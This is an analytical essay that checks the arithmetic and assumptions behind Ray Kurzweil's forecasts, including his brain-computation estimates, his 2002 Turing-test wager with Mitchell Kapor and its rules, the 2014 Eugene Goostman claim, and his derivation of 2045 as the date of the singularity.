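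To predict when computers will match the human brain, Kurzweil estimates the brain's computing speed. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by an average of 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second at each connection. The result is 2 × 10^16, or 20 million billion, calculations per second. He assumes 10 billion people, which gives 2 × 10^26 for the human race. The table compares the formula's results with the milestones he stated.

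| Year | Formula, cps for $1,000 | Equivalent in human brains | Kurzweil's milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | one eight-millionth | none |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | about half | one brain for $1,000 |
| 2029 | 1.2 × 10^18 | about 60 | 1,000 brains in an average personal computer (2008) |
| 2037 | 1.2 × 10^21 | about 60,000 | one brain for one cent |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | about 7 billion | all human brains for $1,000 |

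The milestones from the essay's model agree with the formula to within a year, because computing power that is half the required amount will double in less than a year. The round numbers Kurzweil gives elsewhere in the essay agree less well. He writes that personal computers will match the brain by around 2020 and that $1,000 will buy a thousand brains' worth of computing by 2030, but the formula does not reach a thousand brains until 2032. In 2008 he moved the date for matching all human brains to 2055, six years later than the formula gives, while keeping 2020 for a single brain.

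Kurzweil's mid-century dates depend heavily on the acceleration continuing, but he could get a hardware date before 2029 from an ordinary exponential. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value of about 14 months, a $1,000 computer would match one human brain in about 2027 or 2028, four years later than with acceleration, and all human brains in about 2068, eighteen years later.

According to a note in the essay, his figures from 2000 onward count the simpler calculations used in neural networks instead of ordinary ones. He expected these to cost at least a hundred times less, a saving he equates with about six years of progress. The fitted curve has no hundredfold jump in 2000, though, so it isn't clear whether it includes the saving. If the curve describes ordinary calculations, the saving could bring the date for matching the brain forward to about 2018. If it already includes the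 saving, a machine doing ordinary calculations would not match the brain until late 2029.

### Errors in the brain estimate

Kurzweil acknowledges that his estimate of the brain's computing capacity is very uncertain. In the 2005 appendix, he uses 10^16 calculations per second for reproducing the functions of the brain's regions, and about 10^19 for simulating the detailed behaviour of every neuron and connection. Under the fitted formula, using the larger number moves the date when $1,000 buys the capacity of a human brain from late 2022 to 2031. Moravec and others had speculated that an efficient simulation might need only a thousandth of the computation done by the neurons it copies. Applying that reduction to the 2001 figure would bring the date forward to 2014.

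Repeated doubling closes such gaps quickly. Kurzweil used this argument in 2001 against the physicist Roger Penrose, who had suggested that tiny tubes inside neurons perform quantum computing. Kurzweil replied that even if the tubes made each neuron a thousand times more complex, this would delay machines matching the brain by only about nine years. The table compares his figures with the delays from his formula and from steady growth.

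| Brain estimate too low by a factor of | Kurzweil's delay | Fitted formula | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | not stated | 3 years | 3 years | 7 years |
| 1,000 | about 9 years | 8 to 9 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1 million | 17 years | 16 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 1 billion | about 24 years | 23 years | 30 years | 60 years |

All these figures assume that growth continues through the extra doublings. If machines reached his estimate of one brain on schedule, but then kept improving only by the same absolute amount each year as they were at that point, an estimate ten times too low would add about 12 years and one a thousand times too low about 1,300. If price-performance levelled off before making up the shortfall, machines would never close the gap.

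The argument also deals only with errors in the number of calculations. If the brain does something that nobody knows how to program, a faster computer won't necessarily help.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

The essay's best-known claim is that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Kurzweil derives this figure by assuming that the rate of progress doubles every decade. By 2100 it would be 1,024 times the rate in 2000.

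His total depends on how he adds up the decades. If he credits each decade with the rate reached at its end, the first contains 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly, as an exponential should, the total is about 14,800. He probably used the first method, because it matches his claim that the world would see a century of progress in 25 calendar years. It gives 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and 40 in the next five years, whereas smooth growth would take 30 years to reach 100.

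Applied backwards, the stepped method makes the twentieth century's progress equal to 20 years of progress at the 2000 rate. Kurzweil gave the figure as 25 years in 2001 and 20 in 2004. In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess describes a later version in which the world repeats those 20 years' worth of achievements in 14 years and then again in seven. These figures are closer to the results of smooth doubling, about 12 and a half years and then six and a half, than to those of the stepped method.

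The choice between 15,000 and 20,000 matters little for a claim about orders of magnitude, but the claim also depends on what counts as a year of progress. Kurzweil defines the rate of progress by how quickly paradigm shifts happen, and he supports it with examples such as the printing press, which took about a century to spread, and mobile phones, which took a few years. This definition requires a judgment about which inventions count as paradigm shifts. Sandberg warns that such lists favour recent events, which people remember better and find more dramatic.

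On Kurzweil's own computing curve, the amount of progress in the twenty-first century depends heavily on how a year of progress is defined. If it means the number of doublings in price-performance that took place in 2000, the fitted formula gives the century about 196 years of progress, because the growth rate rises only 3.4-fold in a hundred years. If it means the increase during 2000 in the calculations per second that $1,000 could buy, the century contains more than 10^49 years of progress. Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 lies between the two because he assumed a ten-year doubling for a quantity he never measured in the same way as computing speed.

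The same difficulty arises with what computers can do. A post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, shows the ratings of chess programs rising in almost a straight line for more than thirty years while computing power grew exponentially. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. Progress was therefore exponential when measured in odds, although the steady rise in ratings looks like steep diminishing returns. Other measures may not speed up on any scale. Sandberg reports work by the economist Robin Hanson in which the world economy grew at a roughly constant rate within each of three eras, including the industrial one.

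### Software outside the equations

The model contains no term for intelligent software. W is knowledge of how to build computers, and it could be high even if no one knew how to make a computer understand a joke. In the essay, Kurzweil calls software "even more salient" than hardware. In a talk reprinted in *celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020), he acknowledges that whether the software will arrive is more controversial than whether the hardware will.

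He still expected the software to come mainly from scanning the brain and copying its methods. As evidence that this was possible, he cited Lloyd Watts's working model of part of the human hearing system, which could locate and identify sounds. He also argued that the brain's design must be fairly compact. He estimated that the genome that specifies it, with repetition removed, holds about 100 million bytes in the essay and 23 million in the talk, while a mature brain holds thousands of trillions. He attributed the difference to learning, so engineers would need to copy the design and then educate the machine. However, a compact design can still be very hard to work out, and its size doesn't indicate how long that will take.

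Kurzweil extended the law to brain research so that it would cover software as well as hardware. In his 2005 book, as AI Impacts summarises it, the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases each double about once a year, and working models follow soon after the data. In the appendix he adds that similar formulas apply to computing power and to knowledge of human intelligence, but he fitted no curve to that knowledge. Doubling the data about the brain need not double understanding of it, just as, in his own example, a longer file of radiation readings contains no more order than a shorter one.

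Kurzweil gave one direct measurement of progress in software, a comparison of speech-recognition programs. Between 1985 and 2000, their price fell from $5,000 to $50 and their vocabulary grew from 1,000 words to 100,000. These gains come from a single kind of product and depended partly on faster computers.

The timetable for scanning the brain was also tight. Kurzweil thought the most practical method was to send billions of microscopic robots through the brain's capillaries to record every connection up close. He expected that technology around 2030, a year after his date for the Turing test.

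## 2002: the wager with Mitchell Kapor on the Turing test

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor had founded the software company Lotus Development and made his name with its spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3. Turing had never specified what counts as a pass, so the two men had to agree on that before they could bet.

### The terms of the bet

Their wager is Bet 1 on Long Bets, a public register of wagers owned by the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco non-profit that promotes long-term thinking. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002), published when Wired magazine launched the project, explained that Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly started Long Bets because forecasters rarely face consequences for being wrong. One precedent Kelly cited was from 1980, when the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet Julian Simon that the prices of five metals would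 rise within ten years. They fell by almost half, and Simon won. Anyone could settle that bet by looking up the prices, but a bet on a Turing test is harder to settle because somebody has to stage the test.

Kapor predicted that by 2029 "no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test," and Kurzweil challenged the prediction. The 20,000 dollars will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group Kapor co-founded, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. Wired listed the stake as 10,000 dollars, presumably each man's share.

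*The Rules of Long Bets* requires both sides to pay the Long Now Foundation when they make the bet. The foundation invests the money, keeps half the growth to run the service and adds the rest to the winner's payout. The odds are always even, so the bet shows little about how confident either man was. Someone would take Kurzweil's side whether they thought a pass was 51 per cent likely or certain.

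### How a test would run

Kurzweil drafted the detailed rules in consultation with Kapor, and he later recalled that agreeing on them took months. They appear in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), on Kurzweil's website, KurzweilAI. Kapor wins if no computer has passed the test by the end of 2029.

The rules begin by defining a human and a computer, because Kurzweil expected the line between them to blur. A human is a biological person, as people understood the term in 2001, with no neural implants, no genetic enhancement and no help from an external computer. A computer can use any technology except biological neurons, although it may simulate them. Read literally, the ban on external computers might exclude anyone who thinks with the help of a machine in daily life, so it makes more sense as a ban on getting such help during the test.

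A three-person committee runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or send a designee, and together they choose the third member. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation appoints someone it considers qualified to represent a "middle ground" position. If either man is unavailable, the foundation fills his seat with a person who best represents the views in his essay for the bet.

For each trial, the committee appoints three judges and three human foils whom the judges don't know, even by reputation. Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text for two hours each, which makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial. A session has at least three trials. Three trials take 72 hours of interviews, 18 of them with the computer.

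The committee instructs the foils to respond as humanly as possible, and the computer is meant to do the same. All four candidates may invent their life stories. Kurzweil thought this still left the computer at a disadvantage, because a foil can remember a childhood, while the computer has to make one up and keep it consistent.

### The two conditions for a pass

After the interviews, each judge labels every candidate as human or machine. The computer meets the first condition if at least two of the three judges label it as human.

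Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer meets the second condition if the median of its three ranks equals or exceeds the medians of at least two foils. To pass, it must meet both conditions.

The invented results below show how a computer can meet the first condition and fail the second. In them, each judge labels only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine.

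| | Computer | Foil A | Foil B | Foil C | Label for the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | human |
| Judge 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | human |
| Judge 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | machine |
| Median rank | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | |

Two judges took the computer for human, which is enough for the first condition. But the computer fails because its median rank of 2 beats only that of Foil C, whom two judges ranked as less human than the computer. If Judges 1 and 2 had each swapped the computer with the foil just above it, its median would have been 3, tying with Foil A and beating Foil C, and it would have passed.

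Conversely, a computer can fail the first condition even if its median rank is good enough for the second. The rules don't limit a judge to one "machine" label, so two suspicious judges could each give that label to their two lowest-ranked candidates, including a computer in second-last place.

With only three judges, even a computer indistinguishable from a human could easily fail by chance. Suppose the judges rank all four candidates at random, and each labels only the lowest-ranked one a machine. At least two judges would label the computer human in 84 per cent of trials, but it would meet both conditions in only 56 per cent.

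### What the rules leave open

The rules require at least three trials but include no method for combining the results. In a session of three trials, the perfect impostor would have a 92 per cent chance of success if it had to pass only one, 59 per cent if it had to pass two, and 18 per cent if it had to pass all three. The committee would have to choose a method before anyone knew the results, because afterwards each side would have a reason to prefer a particular one.

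The choice of judges could matter even more. Judges must be human as the rules define it, but they need no expertise, and the committee chooses them using its "best judgment". In arguing their cases, Kapor assumed a smart judge "bent on exposing" the computer, and Kurzweil assumed a competent one. An expert who knows how chatbots usually fail could be much harder to fool than an intelligent person with no such experience. The rules also don't settle whether the same judges can serve in all three trials, which would let them learn the computer's habits.

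The committee's main task is to prevent cheating, but the rules leave it to decide how. It must specify the equipment, instruct the participants and verify that nobody interferes. It would presumably check that no hidden person types the computer's answers and that no human foil helps one side by imitating a machine. It must also devise its own way to break deadlocks.

Kurzweil and Kapor can change the rules by agreement, and the committee can do so if either is unavailable. They may do this only if a rule is inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. The last ground gives them some room to respond if a machine passes in a way that neither Kurzweil nor Kapor would regard as intelligent.

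Kurzweil or his designee, any other committee member, or the Long Now Foundation can call for a session before 2029, and whoever calls it chooses the computer. Kurzweil and the committee members must provide or raise the money for any session they call. The Long Now Foundation can refuse to hold more than two early sessions if they become too much work. The funding requirement doesn't apply to the final session in 2029, but the rules don't specify who pays for it.

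Repeated sessions favour Kurzweil, because he wins the bet if a machine passes any one of them before the deadline. A machine with a 30 per cent chance of passing each session has a 66 per cent chance of passing at least one of three, if the results are independent. The cost of early sessions limits this advantage, but a wealthy company with a promising system could easily pay for them.

### Kapor's argument

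In their essays for the bet, Kapor and Kurzweil disagree mainly about what a machine would need to imitate a person. Kapor, who doesn't challenge Kurzweil's forecasts for computer hardware, argues that people are conscious, have bodies, live in constant contact with their surroundings, and feel emotions that shape what they can think. He argues that a computer has none of this, so it can't have human experiences, and a good judge will expose it by asking about them.

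Kapor anticipated the reply that a computer could learn about human life by reading. He wrote that people learn most of what they know by experience and never put much of it into words, so a machine educated on scanned books would have only the part that somebody wrote down. He could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because he thought both depended on recalling facts. He thought a machine was much less likely to be able to connect ideas in new ways across the whole range of human experience.

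The test uses only text, so the foils can't prove that they are human with knowledge people can't put into words. Kapor's argument about tacit knowledge therefore depends on knowledge that people can put into words when a judge asks, but rarely write down otherwise. There is probably a lot of it. Few books explain how someone carries an overfull cup of coffee upstairs, but most people could describe it. A machine that hasn't read such a description might still work out a good answer from what it has read about cups, stairs and spills.

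Kapor also points to the record of AI research. Early programs that played draughts and proved theorems encouraged forecasts that later failed. In the 1980s investors backed "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules, and lost money when the systems turned out to work only in narrow fields. He suspects Kurzweil is making a similar mistake by treating the brain as a computer, much as earlier scientists compared it to a telephone switchboard. He writes that researchers still knew very little about how the brain interacts with the hormones that regulate emotion. Kurzweil was therefore assuming without proof that copying the brain's information processing would be enough.

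This history is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but a weaker reason to bet that no machine would pass within 27 years. Kapor himself wrote that nobody could foresee when, or even if, a machine would pass. Someone who accepted that uncertainty might not have wanted either side of an even bet.

### Kurzweil's argument and his replies

Kurzweil argues that written language can fully represent human thought. A judge can jump from current events to a candidate's childhood to what it feels like to be embarrassed, and in two hours can ask about almost anything people know. He concludes that a machine could not pass a properly designed test using any set of tricks simpler than human intelligence.

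He then argues that both the hardware and the software will arrive in time. For the hardware, he relies on the law of accelerating returns and predicts that ordinary silicon chips will match his estimate of the brain's capacity before 2020. He again expects the software to come from studying the brain. By his count, scientists had already figured out how two dozen of its several hundred regions work.

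Kurzweil's timetable in the essay is so tight that he could lose the bet if his method worked but took a few years longer than he expected. He gives 20 to 25 years as a conservative estimate for his microscopic brain scanners, which means between 2022 and 2027, although a year earlier he had expected them around 2030. He also expects engineers to understand the brain well enough to recreate its powers "well within thirty years", or well before 2032. They would then have to educate the machine, although he thought it could learn hundreds or thousands of times faster than a child.

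In response to Kapor's point about the body, Kurzweil agrees that a machine needs some way to interact with the world. But he expects people to spend much of their time in virtual reality by 2029, and he thinks a virtual body will work just as well. He also argues that simulating a body is easier than simulating a brain.

Kurzweil concedes more about emotion. He calls understanding and responding to it the most complex thing people do, and he considers it central to the test. But he holds that emotional intelligence is an ability of the brain, to which hormones add only a little complexity, so anyone who copied the brain's methods would copy this ability too.

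Kurzweil sets aside the question of whether a machine that passes the test is conscious. The test measures whether the machine responds convincingly to questions about feelings, and he believes no objective test could show whether it has them. But he predicts that people will treat such machines as conscious, partly because the machines "will get mad at us if we don't".

### Which premises can be tested

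Some of Kurzweil's premises have checkable dates, including that computers would match his figure for the brain's computing power by 2020 and that tiny brain scanners would exist by 2027. The bet doesn't depend on either prediction. Kurzweil wins if a machine passes the test by another method, even if the brain scanning he described never happens.

Kapor's claim about reading is also testable. Engineers can train a machine almost entirely on text, as they now do with language models, and judges can ask it about bodily and emotional experience. If it answers as well as people do, reading is enough for the test, whatever else the machine lacks.

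Kapor's claim about consciousness is much harder to check, because the transcript of a machine passing the test would fit two conclusions equally well. He could conclude that a machine without experiences can imitate someone who has them, which would mean his argument was wrong, or that the machine has experiences, which would mean he was wrong about computers.

A pass would not confirm Kurzweil's claim that only human-level intelligence can pass. To check that, researchers would have to give the winning machine other work that people can do, such as learning an unfamiliar job over several months. If it failed badly at that work, Kurzweil would have won the bet but been wrong that passing requires human-level intelligence. The Long Now Foundation plans a public examination of the original arguments when each bet ends, so the two men's reasons may get some attention as well as the result.

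### Eugene Goostman and the false alarm of 2014

The first widely reported claim of a pass came in June 2014, when the University of Reading announced in *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy, had passed the test at the Royal Society in London. Its creator, Vladimir Veselov, said the persona helped because a boy of that age could claim to know anything but could not reasonably be expected to know everything.

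Five programs competed before 30 judges. In each five-minute round, a judge typed to one program and one person at the same time, so the program had only part of the judge's attention. To pass, a program had to fool more than 30 per cent of the judges, which meant at least 10. According to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, Goostman fooled exactly 10.

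Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial, was among the experts who disputed the claim. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News* that the 30 per cent figure was Turing's forecast, not his pass mark. According to *no the turing test has not been passed* (2014), a post on a Harvard University blog, a real pass would require judges to do no better than chance. These judges had correctly identified the program almost 70 per cent of the time.

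People around the world wrote to congratulate Kurzweil on winning the bet, but he called this premature. Besides complaining about the judges and the time limit, he rejected the organisers' description of the conversations as unrestricted. He argued that the persona, a child whose first language wasn't English, was itself a restriction, because judges could excuse mistakes that would give away a program posing as an adult. When he tried the program, it lost track of the conversation and repeated itself word for word. It asked where he lived, and after he answered, it said he still hadn't told it.

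In his 2005 book, Kurzweil had predicted a period of early claims like this one, which "knowledgeable observers, probably including myself" would debunk. He wrote that by the time most people accepted that a machine had passed, machines would have been able to pass for a long time. He gave up little by rejecting the Goostman claim, since a bad claim was unlikely to survive the committee, but his response does show that he was willing to reject a claim in his own favour when the test was weak.

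Goostman's score also shows how much the wager depends on long interviews. If a fairly poor chatbot had an independent one-in-three chance of fooling each judge, it would fool at least two of the three in about 26 per cent of trials, which is all the vote requires to meet the first condition. But a judge in the wager has two hours with each candidate, and Kurzweil needed only ten messages to expose Goostman.

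The Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether the result was rigorous enough to settle the bet, and Kapor replied "Not at all" (*How hard should the Turing test be?*, 2014).

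## 2005: how Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045

Kurzweil's bet with Kapor covers only a typed conversation and ends in 2029. Three years after making the bet, Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045 in *The Singularity Is Near*. In 2001 he had said only that it would happen shortly before 2050. He arrived at 2045 by comparing the capacity of newly made computers with that of all living human brains. He argued separately that the software would be ready by the end of the 2020s.

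### The calculation

Kurzweil estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 calculations per second (cps), half his 2001 figure. He assumes a population of 10 billion, which gives a total of 10^26 cps for all human brains.

He then estimates the capacity of the computers the world makes in a year. He projects that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 cps and the world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. That is a billion times $1,000, so one year's new machines will have a capacity of 10^26 cps, the same as the human race. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 alone to buy 10^26 cps. The table shows AI Impacts' reconstruction of the steps.

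| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Cps that $1,000 buys | 10^17 | 10^26 |
| Yearly spending on computing | $10^12 | $10^12 |
| Capacity of one year's new machines, cps | 10^26 | 10^35 |
| Capacity of all human brains, cps | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Machines compared with brains | equal | a billion times greater |

Kurzweil is cautious about spending. He starts from a little over 100 billion dollars a year in 2005 and needs it to rise tenfold by 2030. He then holds it at a trillion dollars until the mid-2040s, although under his own law it should keep growing. At the earlier growth rate, spending would reach about four trillion dollars by 2045. This would double capacity two more times and bring the date forward by at most two years.

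The price-performance figures are much bolder, because they require a new kind of hardware. In a Q&A about the book, Kurzweil claims that a cubic inch of carbon nanotube circuitry would be about a hundred million times more powerful than a brain. A $1,000 machine of the mid-2040s would need a hundred cubic inches, or about 1.6 litres. Physics seems to allow far more computation than this, since Kurzweil puts the limit for a cool one-kilogram computer at around 10^42 cps. But we can't infer from a physical limit when such circuits will go on sale, or at what price.

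### A billionfold gain in thirteen years

The two columns of the table are hard to reconcile. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 cps takes 30 doublings. If "early 2030s" means 2032, computing power would have to double about every five months for the 13 years to 2045.

Kurzweil usually describes a slower pace. In the questions and answers, he says information technology doubles in power about every year, which gives a thousandfold gain in ten years, a millionfold gain in twenty and a billionfold gain in thirty. In the Big Think interview *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he shortens the time for a billionfold gain to 25 years because growth itself is speeding up. Counting from 2032, a billionfold gain would arrive in 2062 at the first rate and in 2057 at the second.

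Kurzweil's figure of 10^17 cps is probably too low for his own trend. It applies to ordinary processors, and he says $1,000 might buy 10^20 cps with chips designed for a single task and spare capacity from other computers on the internet. Starting from 10^20 cps, his forecast for 2045 requires only a millionfold gain, with a doubling about every eight months. That rate is close to the curve he fitted in 2001.

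However, the higher figure also changes the forecast for the early 2030s. The machines produced in one year would then have a capacity of 10^29 cps, a thousand times that of all human brains. Kurzweil gives a range of 10^26 to 10^29 cps and calls it roughly equal to human capacity. So at the point he rejects as too early for the singularity, the machines could have anywhere from the same capacity as all human brains to a thousand times as much.

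### Why a billion?

Kurzweil rejects the early 2030s as the date of the singularity because he thinks the machines will not yet bring "a profound expansion of our intelligence", but he expects them to by the mid-2040s.

He makes this harder to accept by arguing, in the same passage, that machines with the same capacity as people would already be more powerful. They would combine human pattern recognition with accurate memory and instant sharing of skills, and would always run at full capacity, while people use their brains poorly. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not cause a profound transformation if those of the mid-2040s would. It suggests that a billionfold ratio might make some sense as an upper bound, meaning that something disruptive should have happened by then.

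On that reading, the large number leaves room for mistakes. If matching a brain took a thousand times more computing than Kurzweil assumed, the machines built in 2045 would still outperform all human brains a millionfold. This margin supports a forecast that the singularity will come by 2045, but gives no reason to expect it in that particular year.

The next table shows when the machines would reach other ratios, with spending fixed at a trillion dollars. The first column of dates assumes steady growth between Kurzweil's two points, taken as 2032 and 2045. The second uses his 2001 formula, and the last assumes price-performance doubles every year from 2032.

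| One year's machines compared with all human brains | Between Kurzweil's two points | 2001 formula | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2032 | 2026 | 2032 |
| 1,000 times | 2036 | 2034 | 2042 |
| 1 million times | 2041 | 2042 | 2052 |
| 1 billion times | 2045 | 2049 | 2062 |

Someone who accepts all of Kurzweil's assumptions about technology can therefore move the date of the singularity to the mid-2030s by deciding that a thousandfold lead is enough. The choice of threshold matters even more if growth doesn't accelerate, because each extra factor of a thousand then adds ten years.

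Kurzweil could reply that on his accelerating curve, a much higher threshold would hardly delay the singularity. Under the 2001 formula, machines would reach even a trillionfold lead in 2055. If the trend holds, they will have an enormous lead by mid-century on almost any definition. But choosing 2045 rather than 2035 or 2055 is a judgement about how large a lead should count.

Kurzweil later kept the 2045 date but used a different figure. According to the publisher's description of his 2024 book, people will enhance their intelligence "a millionfold" by then. This figure compares a person's mind before and after the enhancement, whereas the earlier billionfold figure compares the computers produced in one year with the whole human race.

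### Smaller gaps in the argument

AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil compares the computers made in a single year with all the brains alive at one time. He should have counted every computer in use, including those made in earlier years.

This mistake has little effect on the date. If output doubles every year, last year's machines add half as much capacity as this year's, those from the year before add a quarter, and so on. Together, the older machines can at most double the total, which would bring the date forward by no more than a year. AI Impacts also expects the difference to be small if hardware lasts only a few years.

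Kurzweil lists advantages that machines have over people, but as AI Impacts observes, a machine can have some advantages without being better overall. A computer with a perfect memory that runs all night could still be worse than a person at deciding what is worth working on. Whether a machine is better overall depends on its software, so its capacity in cps isn't enough to determine this.

### Brain scanning and the 2029 date

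AI Impacts' most important criticism of the timetable is that, although Kurzweil argues that software will improve quickly, he never measures its progress in years or compares it with the progress of hardware.

In the first chapter, Kurzweil expects supercomputers to have the capacity to emulate human intelligence by 2010, and personal computers by 2020. He expects software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, in time for a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029. This leaves about as much time for developing the software as he had allowed in 1999.

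Kurzweil expects researchers to have models of every brain region by the mid-2020s, because scanner resolution and the amount of brain data double every year and working models follow soon after. Engineers would not need to copy every connection. The cerebellum, for example, repeats one basic wiring pattern billions of times, so engineers could learn the pattern and reproduce it. They would then combine what they had learned with other AI methods.

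The trend in scanning is slower than it sounds because Kurzweil measures resolution by volume. Each doubling halves the volume of the smallest visible detail, so halving its width takes three doublings. In 2005 the most common type of brain scan, functional MRI, showed details one to three millimetres across. Kurzweil describes a resolution just under 200 nanometres as approaching what full reverse engineering needs. Reaching 200 nanometres from one millimetre takes about 37 doublings. At one doubling a year, scanners outside the skull would get there in about 2042, long after the models were due.

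Sharper methods already existed, but they covered only a small patch of living brain or required a dead one. Early versions of a camera at the University of Pennsylvania could scan about a hundred cells at once in a living animal whose brain surface was exposed. A machine at Texas A&M University could slice and scan an entire mouse brain at a resolution of 250 nanometres in a month. Since Kurzweil wants only the general wiring pattern of each region, scans of sliced brains might be enough for much of the work.

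To observe a whole living brain in that much detail, Kurzweil again relies on nanobots, microscopic robots in the capillaries that would send their readings to a computer by radio. The walls of the brain's blood vessels keep most large objects out of the surrounding tissue, but nearly every neuron is within two or three cell widths of a capillary. A nanobot could therefore stay in the blood and either push a very thin arm through the wall or scan the neurons from inside the vessel. He expected this technology in the 2020s. That part of his timetable depends on somebody inventing a new machine, so he can't date it by extending the curve for existing scanners.

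Kurzweil gave no clear rate for the step from data to understanding. He still counted a couple of dozen modelled brain regions out of several hundred, as he had in 2002, and he expected researchers to understand all of them within two decades. Going from a couple of dozen to several hundred takes only about four doublings, so if understanding had doubled every year, as the data did, researchers would have finished by about 2009. By allowing twenty years, Kurzweil implicitly accepted that understanding grows much more slowly than data, but he didn't explain why he chose twenty.

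Kurzweil's precedent was the sequencing of the human genome. He recalls that in 1990 biochemists doubted anyone could finish it in fifteen years, because they had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it. They were wrong, since sequencing got faster every year. This is a fair warning against judging a project by its first year. But everyone could see how much of the genome was left because it has a known number of letters, whereas nobody has a similar count for the ideas needed to explain a brain.

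AI Impacts concludes that settling the matter would require better measures of progress in neuroscience and a better idea of how that progress bears on software. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, later disputed Kurzweil's view of how fast understanding of the brain grows.

### Merging with machines

Kurzweil also expects nanobots to connect people's brains to computers, beginning in the 2020s. The connection would first help with routine work such as memory and processing what the senses pick up, and later with learning skills, recognising patterns and reasoning. The nanobots could also replace the signals from a person's eyes, ears and skin with those of a virtual world.

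In an essay he reissued in 2020, Kurzweil contrasts machinery that would be in billions of places in the brain with "one thin pipe" between a brain and a computer. The machinery would in effect multiply the brain's hundred trillion connections by a million.

The machine part eventually dominates because it keeps improving, while the biological part stays about the same. If the added machinery started with one per cent of the brain's capacity and doubled every year, it would equal the brain in less than seven years and have a thousand times its capacity in less than seventeen. Kurzweil expects the machine part to dominate in the 2030s and to be billions of times more capable than the biological part in the 2040s.

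He also expects that by the end of the 2030s engineers will be able to scan a whole person and run the copy on a computer. But he considers the gradual route more important, in which people move most of their thinking to machines without noticing when it happens. In his view the result is still a human civilisation, because he defines people by their drive to reach beyond their limits rather than by their biology.

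Kurzweil's calculation of 2045 estimates only when the world will produce a certain amount of computer hardware. He counts every computer made in a year, whether it is inside someone's head or running a warehouse. Computers could therefore reach his billionfold ratio without a single nanobot in anyone's brain, and people could greatly extend their minds while the ratio was still far below a billion.

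### Machines that improve themselves

Merging with machines also differs from the "intelligence explosion" that I. J. Good described, in which machines design better machines and surpass human intelligence. That process would not require connecting machines to human brains. It could begin as soon as a machine was as good at engineering as the people who built it, which on Kurzweil's dates would be around 2029.

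Kurzweil also expects self-improvement, and sometimes uses it to define the singularity. In the questions and answers, he writes that machines will redesign themselves faster and faster until people without enhancements can't follow, and that this "will mark the Singularity". A few lines later he gives the year 2045 and the billionfold ratio.

The difference is in what happens to people. In a dialogue that closes the first chapter, Kurzweil has Ned Ludd, the legendary machine breaker, say that humans would be "out of the loop". Later, a woman from 2004 asks a character from 2048 about machine knowledge as opposed to human knowledge, and he answers that his kind like to think of it all as one civilisation. People who want to keep up can join their minds to the machines.

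Kurzweil also gives self-improvement a more modest role than Good did. Critics had objected that technical change can't keep accelerating, because it would become too fast for people to manage. Kurzweil replies that machines will take over the work, allowing the trend to continue. Self-improving machines keep progress on the curve in his account, but in Good's they could push it far higher. If Good is right, a machine that reached human level in 2029 might transform the world before 2045.

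Kurzweil's 2045 forecast could also come true under one definition but not the other. If machines in data centres are by then redesigning themselves too quickly for anyone to follow, but nobody has connected a brain to them, he would have been right about the redesign cycle and wrong about the merger.

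## From 2002: objections to the law and the replies

Kurzweil's dates assume that computing power will keep growing exponentially, and the 2045 date also assumes that the rest of technology will speed up with it. Critics have disputed both assumptions. One critic, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, published a history of the universe's major turning points in 2002. Kurzweil used it in 2005 as evidence for the law of accelerating returns, but Modis believes it shows that change is about to slow down.

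### The milestone chart

Modis (2012) writes in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that he built the data by collecting 15 timelines listing 302 events and grouping the events into 28 clusters, which he calls milestones. The first is the big bang, and the last combines the internet with the sequencing of the human genome. Modis (2024) writes in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* that Kurzweil presented the data in four charts near the start of *The Singularity Is Near*.

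Kurzweil plots each event as a point on two logarithmic axes. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next event on the list. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, and Kurzweil reads the line as a single process of acceleration running from biology into technology.

A line like this means the gap after each event is a roughly fixed share of the time between that event and today. In Modis's data, the share is usually a little over half. For example, the cluster that includes the Cambrian explosion is dated to 430 million years ago, and the next milestone came 220 million years later. The Industrial Revolution is dated to 223 years before 2000, and the next milestone came 123 years later.

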